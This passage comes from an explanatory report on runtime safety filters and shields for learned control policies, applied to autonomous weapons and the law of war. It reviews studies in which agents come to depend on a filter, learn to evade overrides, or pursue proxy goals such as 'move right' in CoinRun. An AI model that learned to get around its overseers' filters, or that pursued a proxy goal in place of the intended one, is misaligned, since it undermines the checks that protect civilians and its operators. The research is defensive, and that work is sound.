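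Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is a drone's distance from a boundary in meters and α(h) is 0.1h. The drone may approach the boundary at up to 100 meters per second when it is 1,000 meters away and at up to 20 when it is 200 meters away, and it may not approach at all once it reaches the boundary. If the policy commands 60 meters per second toward the boundary at a distance of 200 meters, the filter reduces this to 20 and does not change any sideways motion.

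A real airplane cannot change its velocity at will because it has to roll to turn. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, built safety functions that account for this. In simulation, their filter simultaneously kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and from geofences (boundaries drawn on a map).

The filter uses the aircraft's measured state, the flight controller's command and the positions of whatever the aircraft must avoid. Its design assumes that the equations describe the aircraft well and that the aircraft can carry out the corrections. Molnar and colleagues note that their formula does not limit the size of a correction, and that the formal guarantee is lost if engineers simply cap the commands at what the aircraft can do. Molnar and colleagues tuned their controllers to keep the commands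 reasonable in simulation and left a full solution for later work.

Barrier functions suit commands that vary smoothly, such as speed and roll. The decision to release a bomb is a yes or a no, so the smallest correction a barrier-function filter can make to "release" is "do not release". For that decision, the filter adds nothing to what the governor already does.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested a related filter, called Guardrails, on a full-size jet. At each moment it simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and finds how close the aircraft would come to any limit along the way. This margin, h, determines how much of the pilot's command gets through:

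command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command, with w = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. Far from any limit, w is close to zero and the pilot has full control. When the margin reaches zero, w is 1 and the backup flies the aircraft. Guardrails thus avoids the sudden takeover of a simplex filter. It also saves computing time by not calculating the smallest possible correction.

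The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Guardrails passed all 14 test points over five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024. The test points covered limits on the g-force felt by the pilot (0.2 to 4 g), an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and combinations of these.

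The pilot had instructions to try to break the limits. In the g-force test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than 4 g. In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll back toward it. One test combined the geofence, the altitude floor and the g-force limits, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them over ten minutes.

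The results were good, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the filter restricted only the command, and the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than in the filter's model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot's inputs and the filter's corrections opposed each other. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Its model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, so the flights are encouraging evidence that a filter built on a simplified model can work on a real machine.

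A human gave all the commands in these tests, although learned policies have flown the same aircraft in the DARPA dogfights discussed later. The mathematics does not depend on where the commands come from, so there is some reason to expect similar results with a learned policy. But it might produce combinations of commands that no pilot thought to try, and little can be learned about rare failures from 14 test points. The larger difference from targeting is that instruments in the flights measured every quantity the filter had to limit.

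### Which rules of war a filter can check

A programmer can write the core of the distinction rule for a shield in one line, G(strike → ¬civilian), which means that a strike never hits a civilian. The logic is simpler than for the water tank, but no instrument can measure whether someone is a civilian the way a gauge measures the tank's water level.

| Limit | What the filter compares | Where the information comes from | What a new battlefield can change |
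|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude or distance | A measurement and a fixed number | Altimeter, rangefinder | Sensor accuracy |
| Assigned area and period | Position and time with the mission order | Satellite navigation, clock | Jamming or false position signals |
| Protected sites | The expected blast area with a list of sites | A map from before the mission | New hospitals or shelters that the map lacks |
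| Civilian status | A label and its certainty with a threshold | A target classifier or a person | What a vehicle, a garment or a movement implies |
| Excessive harm | Expected harm with the amount the target justifies | A harm estimate and a rating of military advantage | Who is nearby, and what the target is worth |

The computable limits can meet much of what the law requires. A weapon kept in an area without civilians does not need to recognize them. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers point out in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that a weapon with a poor ability to tell military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if it operates only underwater. An attacker can also skip the tests of civilian harm if the weapon operates in a purely military environment. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly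 this way.

A geographic limit protects civilians only while the area stays empty of them. If refugees walk in, the target coordinates are still within the permitted area, so the filter does not block the attack. In a town, a filter would have to assess directly whether people are civilians and whether the harm to them would be excessive.

Proportionality is especially difficult to enforce because someone must estimate the military advantage before a system can apply the rule. The governor relies on a prior rating of the target's importance, and the agents in Maathuis's experiments also received the military advantage as an input. Moving the calculation from a reward function to a filter makes this value easier to inspect and change, but no easier to determine.

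### When filter and policy share a classifier

The pickup-truck example from the previous section illustrates the risk of a filter that relies on the same perception as the policy. The chance that a pickup truck indicated a civilian rose from 2 percent in the training region to 30 percent in the new one, so the frozen policy would hit an average of 6 civilians in 20 encounters.

Suppose we add a governor that requires 95 percent certainty that the target is a combatant. That certainty comes from a classifier, a program that labels camera images. The classifier learned from data in the training region, where 98 percent certainty was accurate for these trucks. In the new region it still assigns 98 percent to the same kind of truck, but the true figure is now 70 percent. The governor applies its rule correctly and approves every strike, so the expected number of civilian hits is still 6.

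Raising the threshold to 99 percent would block all these strikes, but it would also have blocked similar strikes in the training region, where 98 of every 100 targets were combatants. A higher penalty involved the same trade-off.

What matters is how often the filter misses the particular civilians whom the policy has already misjudged:

chance of hitting a civilian = chance that the policy wrongly proposes a strike × chance that the filter misses that error

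The table applies this to the six civilians in the new region. The percentages for the second sensor are invented.

| Source of the filter's information | Share of the policy's errors that the filter misses | Expected civilian hits in 20 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier | 100% | 6 |
| Second sensor that often makes the same mistakes | 70% | 4.2 |
| Second sensor whose mistakes are unrelated | 20% | 1.2 |

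*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning in proposing a legal architecture for autonomous systems. If safeguards fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act passes all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one, so each added safeguard lowers it. The benefit is smaller when safeguards tend to fail together. Blycha and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations.

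It is hard to ensure that two classifiers make unrelated mistakes when a weapon is trained in simulation. Even if their designs differ, both may have learned from the same simulator, in which the same programmers decided what civilians drive and wear. A different type of sensor helps with fog or darkness, but it helps less if civilians in the new region drive the same trucks as soldiers, because an accurate radar image of the truck is just as misleading as an accurate photograph. The filter then needs other information, such as recent intelligence about who uses the road. Arkin's design has an input for outside intelligence, but a weapon that has lost its radio link could not receive updates.

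A filter that shares the policy's classifier still has some value. If the policy chose to fire at someone the classifier had correctly labeled a civilian, perhaps because the reward for a nearby target was high, the filter would stop it. But it doesn't protect against the classifier's errors, which a change of region often causes.

### Designs that write the legal tests into software

Kwik and colleagues propose to split the work between learned components and explicit legal rules. The learned components list the available attacks, predict what each might do and score the results for military advantage and harm to civilians. Human annotators would supply the examples for this scoring. Ordinary, readable code would then apply the legal tests. The proportionality test, for example, is

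expected civilian harm / military advantage ≤ p

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Another test covers Article 57(3), which deals with a choice between targets that offer a similar advantage, and selects the one that endangers civilians less. Others check for treaty violations and for ways to reduce the harm further. The software ranks whatever passes all the tests by military advantage.

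A lawyer could read these tests and see which one an attack had failed, which is an improvement over a penalty whose effects are spread through the weights of a network. However, the explicit half is reliable only if the numbers it receives are accurate. Suppose p is 0.5 and the learned half gives a strike an advantage of 8 and a harm of 2. The ratio is 0.25, so the strike passes. If houses in the new region hold three times as many people as those in the training data, the harm should be 6 and the ratio 0.75, so the strike should fail. Unless the learned half accounts for the difference, the strike will still pass.

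The threshold p, much like the penalty in training, sets how much harm the test accepts for a given military advantage. It has meaning only relative to the annotators' scales, so doubling every score for military advantage would double the harm the test accepts.

This position paper describes a system that nobody built. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult. They expect earlier progress on tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian aircraft. In their design, the commander sets the goals, and each armed force decides whether a person or a machine performs a given test.

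A different approach is to check the whole mission before launch. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a chart of goals. The vehicle leaves each goal when it succeeds, fails permanently, or detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. Software then tries to prove that the vehicle can complete its goals and that no route through the chart ends in a violation. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

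The proof depends on a property called canIdentify, which means that the vehicle can recognize an imminent breach of a given constraint. The mission model treats this as a fact about the vehicle, but it may be true in one harbor and false in another with different ships and weather, and the proof would be the same in both. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability, and they also assume that the people who write the plan have already settled any conflicts between ethical priorities.

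### A legal architecture around the weapon

The broader proposal by Blycha and colleagues covers business software as well as weapons. A registry would tie each autonomous system to a responsible person or organization. The system's authority would come from documents whose clauses are both legal text and executable code. A component called the legal interlock would check each act against these clauses beforehand. It could allow the act, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to a central system for a decision.

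For a military system, the clauses would contain the mission plan, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A chip inside the machine would apply some of them even without a radio link. These clauses would limit the area, period and classes of target, and the system would lose its authority outside those limits. A commander and a legal officer would both have to approve specified types of attack before the system used force. An unauthorized update to the learned model could cancel the system's authority, which would help ensure that the weapon in use is the one lawyers reviewed.

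Most of these limits are computable. Blycha and colleagues leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Software may inform these people but not replace them. Blycha and colleagues also accept that anything the drafters forgot to mention stays unconstrained, and that frequent requests can tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. The architecture would record who approved an act but could not ensure that the person had thought about it.

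There is little evidence yet on how well this would work. The worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and a later paper is meant to cover lethal weapons. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls are under way, but no results have been published.

Blycha and colleagues compare a commander who approves such clauses to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance and remains responsible for the resulting trades. The comparison holds as long as the chosen conditions capture what matters, as a price limit does for many investors. They may not do so in the ICRC's example of a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use, because every condition in the clause could still be met after the bus had become unlawful to attack.

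A weapon in radio contact could query its commander about the bus. Without contact, it could neither do this nor obtain the two approvals, so its designers would have to either make it hold fire or let it act on approvals given before launch. In the second case, the commander and the legal officer would be predicting who would be on the bus.

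## What an agent learns when a filter guards its training

Developers can also run a filter while the agent is still learning. On a real machine this prevents crashes during trial and error, and in a simulator it saves time otherwise spent on failed attempts. It also lets the policy practice with the filter it will have when deployed. But a policy with a clean training record may have followed the rule by itself, or it may have kept proposing violations that the filter caught.

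In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, in which an untrained network steered a simulated drone through narrow mazes. With a filter, the drone never touched a wall, but it never reached its goal either. Without the filter, it hit a wall on every flight.

### The 880-agent study

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained 880 agents to find out how much agents come to depend on a filter (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that tightened as it approached its target.

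The study covered four filters (two simplex and two barrier-function designs) and five training setups:

- no filter and no penalties
- penalties for violations, but no filter
- a filter alone
- a filter, plus a small penalty whenever it intervened
- a filter whose corrected action went into the training data as if the agent had chosen it

The researchers trained ten agents for each combination, varying only the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. They tested each policy in 100 runs, with the filter on and off. The table gives the docking results for agents trained with PPO and tested with the "implicit" simplex filter, which simulates its backup controller to determine when to intervene.

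| Training setup | 2D: success with filter on / off | 2D: violations per run, filter off | 3D: success with filter on / off | 3D: violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalties | 0.73 / 0.27 | 144 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 149 |
| Penalties, no filter | 0.91 / 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Filter alone | 0.92 / 0.34 | 148 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 152 |
| Filter and intervention penalty | 0.73 / 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 1.2 |

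When the filter was removed in 2D docking, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34 for agents trained with the filter alone, and from 0.73 to 0.46 for agents also penalized for triggering it. In 3D, the penalized agents did just as well without the filter. Agents trained with penalties and no filter were consistently among the best in the study.

The violation counts are more worrying than the success rates. Once the filter was off, agents trained with only the filter broke the speed limit about as often as agents with no safety training. With the other simplex filter, 2D agents trained without penalties still docked 83 percent of the time after the filter was removed, nearly as often as before, but they averaged 155 violations in runs of about 230 steps. A weapon test that measured only mission success would miss this kind of failure.

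Recording the filter's corrected action in the training data worked worst. PPO agents trained this way almost never docked. On the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for an average of 65 steps with it off.

Whether an agent depended on the filter also varied with the random seed, so two agents trained the same way can differ. Developers would therefore have to test each finished policy, not just the training method. The docking evidence comes mainly from PPO, because agents trained with soft actor-critic, the study's other algorithm, rarely docked under any setup.

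### Why the agent gets no signal

When a filter replaces an unsafe action, the agent never experiences the consequences of the action it proposed. In most of these setups, the training data pair the proposed action with the reward that followed the filter's safe substitute, so the unsafe proposal looks harmless.

In the pickup-truck example, where a hit on a combatant earned 10 points and a hit on a civilian cost 100, this removes the penalty altogether. Suppose that a filter in the simulator blocks every shot at a civilian. If the cue means a civilian with probability p, proposing to fire is now worth

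10(1 − p) + 0 × p = 10(1 − p)

This is positive for every p below 1, so the agent learns to propose firing even at people who are almost certainly civilians. Without the filter, it held fire once p passed about 9 percent.

The filter also removes the incentive to learn the difference between civilians and combatants. In the training region, an agent that could tell them apart earned 2 extra points per encounter. With a perfect filter, that advantage disappears, because the filter blocks every shot at a civilian and an agent that always proposes to fire loses no points for hitting them.

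*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where a shield blocked moves that risked a collision. Agents that received no feedback on blocked moves did not learn the constraint. The paper also tested "informed shields", which deducted 100 points for each blocked move. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the more aggressive of the paper's agents won after training.

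| Training | Wins with shield off | Wins with shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with feedback | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with feedback | 741 | 925 |

Feedback helped, but agents trained without a shield still did best when tested without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty may explain this. The shield penalized moves that could lead to a collision later, while the unshielded agents lost points for the collision itself, which may be easier to learn from.

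As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes, the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's formal guarantee.

### How large the penalty must be

The truck example also shows why a small penalty for interventions may have little effect. If the agent loses k points for each blocked shot, the earlier formula for its tolerance becomes 10/(10 + k).

| Penalty per blocked shot | The agent proposes firing if the chance of a civilian is below |
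|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |

Only a penalty of 100, the same as for an actual civilian hit, restores the original tolerance. Hamilton and colleagues deducted 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened, while docking earned 1 point. The penalized 2D agents in the first table averaged 108 interventions per run with the filter on, which lowered their scores by about 0.11 points. Such a small deduction may be part of why they stayed dependent on the filter, although the same penalty was enough in 3D. The researchers left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

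*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested a training penalty for filter corrections on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. The penalty was the square of the filter's correction multiplied by a weight. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the drone's score fell from 213 and 214 with the filter on to 11 and 31 with it off, out of a possible 250. With weights of 10 and 100, it still scored 211 and 202 with the filter off. Even at the largest weight, though, the drone broke its limits without the filter, so the paper advises against removing it.

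The most encouraging result is from *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained simulated agents to reach a goal among obstacles, and penalized them for proposing unsafe moves and for differing from the filter's choice. They then tested the agents in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
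| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty alone | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Agents trained with the filter alone did worse when it was removed than agents with no safety training. Adding the penalty prevented most of the damage, and a humanoid robot trained with both avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter. Even so, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. That increase may be tolerable for a robot navigating around obstacles, but a similar increase in unlawful strikes would not be.

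If the filter makes mistakes, an agent penalized for interventions can avoid the penalty either by no longer proposing violations or by proposing ones that the filter misses. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some learning algorithms ignore overrides, while others learn to avoid them. A weapon trained with the second kind of algorithm might learn to attack from angles at which its classifier rarely recognizes civilians. In a simulator, developers can reduce this risk by basing the penalty on the true list of civilians instead of on the filter's interventions.

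### Whether the reward can replace the filter

Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that developers could train with penalties and leave the filter out. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) offers less support for that idea. Its agents balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, choosing each command and how long to wait before the next. The goal was to wait as long as possible without losing stability. When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart and the drone strayed much further from their positions. The remaining reward favored stability but could not replace the filter.

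Because the override and the penalty were removed together, this comparison cannot show which of them mattered. A more relevant comparison replaced the override with an automatically adjusted penalty, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier, and the violation rate reached 35 percent on the drone. But the same kind of penalty led to no violations on a more complex drone with a different learning algorithm. Penalties can sometimes prevent violations without the filter, but none of these studies offers a way to predict when.

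How many violations are acceptable depends on the constraint. The best agents in the 880-agent study still averaged about one violation per run without the filter, which is a small number for a spacecraft speed limit but would be a very large one if each violation were a strike on civilians.

### Dependence and transfer

Nearly all of these tests took place in the training environment or in new layouts of the same kind. They measure whether a policy depends on its filter, not whether its compliance transfers to a new battlefield. Hamilton and colleagues left noisy observations and transfer to real robots for future work.

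Findeisen and colleagues did test their drone in mazes it had not seen, though its policy learned by copying an expert controller rather than from rewards. With the smallest training set, the policy trained with a filter reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights and touched no walls. With the filter bypassed, it reached the goal 78 times and hit a wall six times. All six collisions happened at one bend, with one of the three training seeds.

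An agent that rarely needs its filter in training may still need it when conditions change. Haroon and colleagues' cart policy needed an override on only about 0.04 percent of steps under normal conditions, but on 13.9 percent when the cart was 30 percent lighter.

The tasks were also easier than targeting because the agents could observe the positions and speeds that determined whether they were breaking the rule. The experiments are good evidence that a filter can suppress the training signal, since that follows from how the agent learns, but their success rates are weak evidence of how often a weapon would break the law.

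### When a weapon's filter is off, fails or changes

If a commander can switch the filter off, the developers should assume that someone eventually will. They could train the policy with substantial penalties and test it in simulation with the filter off, counting violations as well as completed missions. They could also build the weapon so that it cannot fire unless the filter is running. This safeguard does not depend on what the policy learned, so it is safer where holding fire is an acceptable backup.

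Keeping the filter on after training does not fully protect civilians if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second cue indicates a civilian half the time. An agent trained with a penalty of 100 holds fire when it sees the cue, while an agent trained behind a perfect filter that gives it no feedback proposes to fire every time. Over 20 encounters, the second agent proposes to attack about 10 civilians. If the deployed filter misses 20 percent of them, the weapon hits about two. With the same faulty filter, the first agent hits none because it holds fire.

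This could easily happen if the filter had access to the true status of every figure in the simulator but relied on a classifier in deployment. The policy would then face a different filter on its first real mission. Training with the deployed classifier, including its errors, would reduce the mismatch, as long as the penalties were still based on the true labels.

There is a good argument for keeping a filter on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, provided the same filter stays on when the policy is used. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to work with their filters, also describes using one filter throughout as critical.

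A weapon's filter may have to change because rules of engagement differ between operations. If the new filter is looser, proposals that the old one always blocked will go through. If it is stricter, the policy may stop functioning. In one of Findeisen and colleagues' mazes, a filter added after training brought the drone to a halt because the policy kept proposing the same move and the filter kept reducing it to nothing. In 3D docking, one of Hamilton and colleagues' barrier-function filters intervened at every step and cut the success of agents trained without it from 0.80 to 0.03. The whole system therefore needs new tests when the filter changes, even if the policy's weights stay the same.

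## Whether the agent learned the rule or something that resembled it

A policy can pass every test in its simulator, even with its filter off, without having learned the rule its designers intended. If the simulator contains only uniformed combatants who are lawful targets and civilians without uniforms, a policy that spares everyone the law protects acts identically to one that spares everyone without a uniform. The two policies differ when a fighter wears jeans or a uniformed soldier surrenders.

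This risk is called goal misgeneralization. The agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. The goal or feature it follows instead is called a proxy.

### Incompetence, bad rewards and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

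When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

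An incompetent weapon may stall or miss, but one with a misgeneralized goal would find and hit the wrong people. Better engineering may not help, because an agent that gets better at predicting its surroundings may plan better toward the wrong goal, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended task after a little more training. If a weapon's camera cannot detect raised hands, the weapon lacks a capability and needs a better sensor. If the camera shows the hands clearly and the policy fires anyway, the problem is what the policy learned.

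A badly written reward is a different fault from a misgeneralized goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by how the agent scores on the training reward. An agent exploiting a bad reward scores well on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it in the new situation. A simulator that never penalizes attacks on wounded soldiers has a bad reward. If it penalizes those attacks correctly, but every wounded soldier in it lies beside an ambulance, the policy may learn to spare people beside ambulances instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, which seems likely for a weapon because the labels leave out so much of the law.

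### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which varied in many ways but always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

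They then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. The agents still collected some coins. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent's score hardly changed, which suggests it had mostly been running into coins by accident.

"Go to the end wall" would explain this behavior as well as "move right" does. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward, instead gave the highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two networks were trained together on a correct reward, but they learned different proxies for the coin.

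Placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents go for the coin far more often.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of information. Training selects weights that score well on the situations it includes. If two sets of weights score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, even perfectly accurate feedback does not favor either one. Which set training produces then depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on which patterns the network learns most easily.

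The failure can also occur when training contains the information that was missing in the earlier case. In another of their experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, learned to collect shields. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

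The agent's own success changed the conditions here, and a weapon's success could do the same. Once a weapon has destroyed the armed vehicles in an area, the people left are mostly civilians, the wounded and soldiers ready to surrender. Short training missions might end before that point.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it.

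### How an average hides rare cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the cases that distinguish the true goal from a similar one have to be before ordinary training can miss them. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze layout. V(π; θ) is the expected score of policy π on level θ under the true goal, scaled between 0 and 1.

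On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

Standard training maximizes the average score over the training levels, and in practice it stops within some small distance ε of the maximum. Consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere:

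- On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing.
- On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α.
- If α ≤ ε, training can therefore accept this policy as good enough.
- In deployment, its average loss can exceed βC.

Suppose soldiers surrender in 0.1 percent of training missions and 50 percent of real ones, ε is 1 percent, and attacking soldiers who surrender lowers the score by 0.8 of the maximum. A policy that ignores surrender then loses, on average, less than 0.001 of the maximum score in training and about 0.4 in use. The theorem implies only that training may end with such a policy.

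Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

An adversary chooses the training levels on which the policy has the highest regret. If the policy pursues a proxy, these are the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, so the policy keeps training on them until it changes. A policy that can observe which level it is on could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every level the adversary could have chosen, and therefore on any mix of those levels it meets later.

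A weapon often cannot observe the facts it needs to follow the rule. Suppose two kinds of mission look identical to its sensors. In the first, the people are combatants and firing earns 10 points. In the second, they are civilians and firing loses 100. Holding fire has a regret of 10 in the first kind, and firing has a regret of 100 in the second. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret fires at random one time in eleven, which gives a regret of about 9 in both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by allowing for the regret that no policy can avoid. The guarantee still holds, but it does not make the policy treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt, as the Protocol requires.

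### What the maze tests found

The researchers tested both approaches on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The standard approach was domain randomization, which draws varied levels from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 10 percent, with 100 percent as a comparison, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

| True goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
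|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where the cheese usually is | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish that usually holds it | About 1% |
| Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels. In the mazes with a dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, standard training achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

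The regret-based methods store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. The more advanced method also adds edited copies of them. In the corner mazes, every version learned the right goal when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. The best version was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

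That version calculated the best possible score on each level exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The practical versions estimated this as the highest score the agent had achieved on the level so far. With this estimate, the more advanced method did worse than standard training in the mazes with keys and chests. The agents rarely got high scores on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate understated the regret there. Some policies also still failed to go to the cheese in certain positions.

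When no distinguishing levels existed, regret-based training helped only if the edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on those levels. For a weapon, this means somebody must have put surrender into the simulator and labeled it correctly. Regret-based training can then give a rare case more weight, but it cannot add a case the simulator is unable to produce.

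The adversary that looked for the lowest score instead of the highest regret mostly chose mazes in which the cheese was out of reach, and the agents learned almost nothing.

### Predicting the proxy from the training

Developers would know which levels to add if they could predict what an agent will learn from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this for 108 agents, each trained on a different sequence of tasks. Each agent learned to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second one. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, ran each of 276 pairings 100 times, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

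The agents chose fairly consistently, even though their training hadn't specified how to choose. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairings, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the clear-cut pairings in the remaining quarter.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. After training on a second object, they were still somewhat attracted to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the second training strengthened the attraction to that feature, and the agents learned much less about the new feature.

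The maze result could matter for a weapon trained in stages. Suppose developers first train it on armed fighters in uniform, then on armed fighters in ordinary clothes so that it stops relying on uniforms to identify fighters. Both groups carry rifles, so if the maze result carries over, the second stage may mainly strengthen the weapon's response to rifles and endanger armed civilians such as herders and shop guards. Training on both kinds of fighter and on armed civilians from the start would be safer than adding some of these groups later.

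Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence alone. They added agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear-cut pairings, or 79.0 percent on a measure that leaves out runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3 percent on the first measure. The researchers calculated these percentages on the same data they used to fit the model, but its main error measure was only slightly worse on training sequences left out of the fitting.

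The study used one kind of maze and one network design, with a single training run per sequence. It tested only what agents approach, since touching a wrong object carried no penalty. One error in eight clear-cut cases would be far too many for certifying a weapon, but that accuracy may be good enough to suggest which features testers should vary first.

### Proxies for civilian status

The hypothetical examples in the table apply the same reasoning to the rule "do not attack civilians". In each, the policy earns a perfect score as long as the proxy always matches civilian status in the simulator.

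| What the policy learned | Why it works in the simulator | What happens when the two diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Spare people without a uniform | All combatants wear one | It attacks uniformed soldiers who surrender and civilians in camouflage jackets, and ignores fighters in plain clothes |
| Spare people without a visible weapon | All civilians are unarmed | It attacks herders and guards who carry rifles |
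| Spare whatever the simulator marks | Civilian figures share a texture or a way of walking that combatants lack | Real civilians lack the mark, so it attacks them like anyone else |
| Spare people in homes, schools and markets | Civilians appear nowhere else | It attacks families fleeing along a road |
| Spare people who are not running | Only combatants run | It attacks civilians running for shelter |

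An agent that treats a uniform as the sign of a lawful target can fire on a soldier who has surrendered, which is unlawful. It can also ignore a fighter in plain clothes, which is a military failure but breaks no rule.

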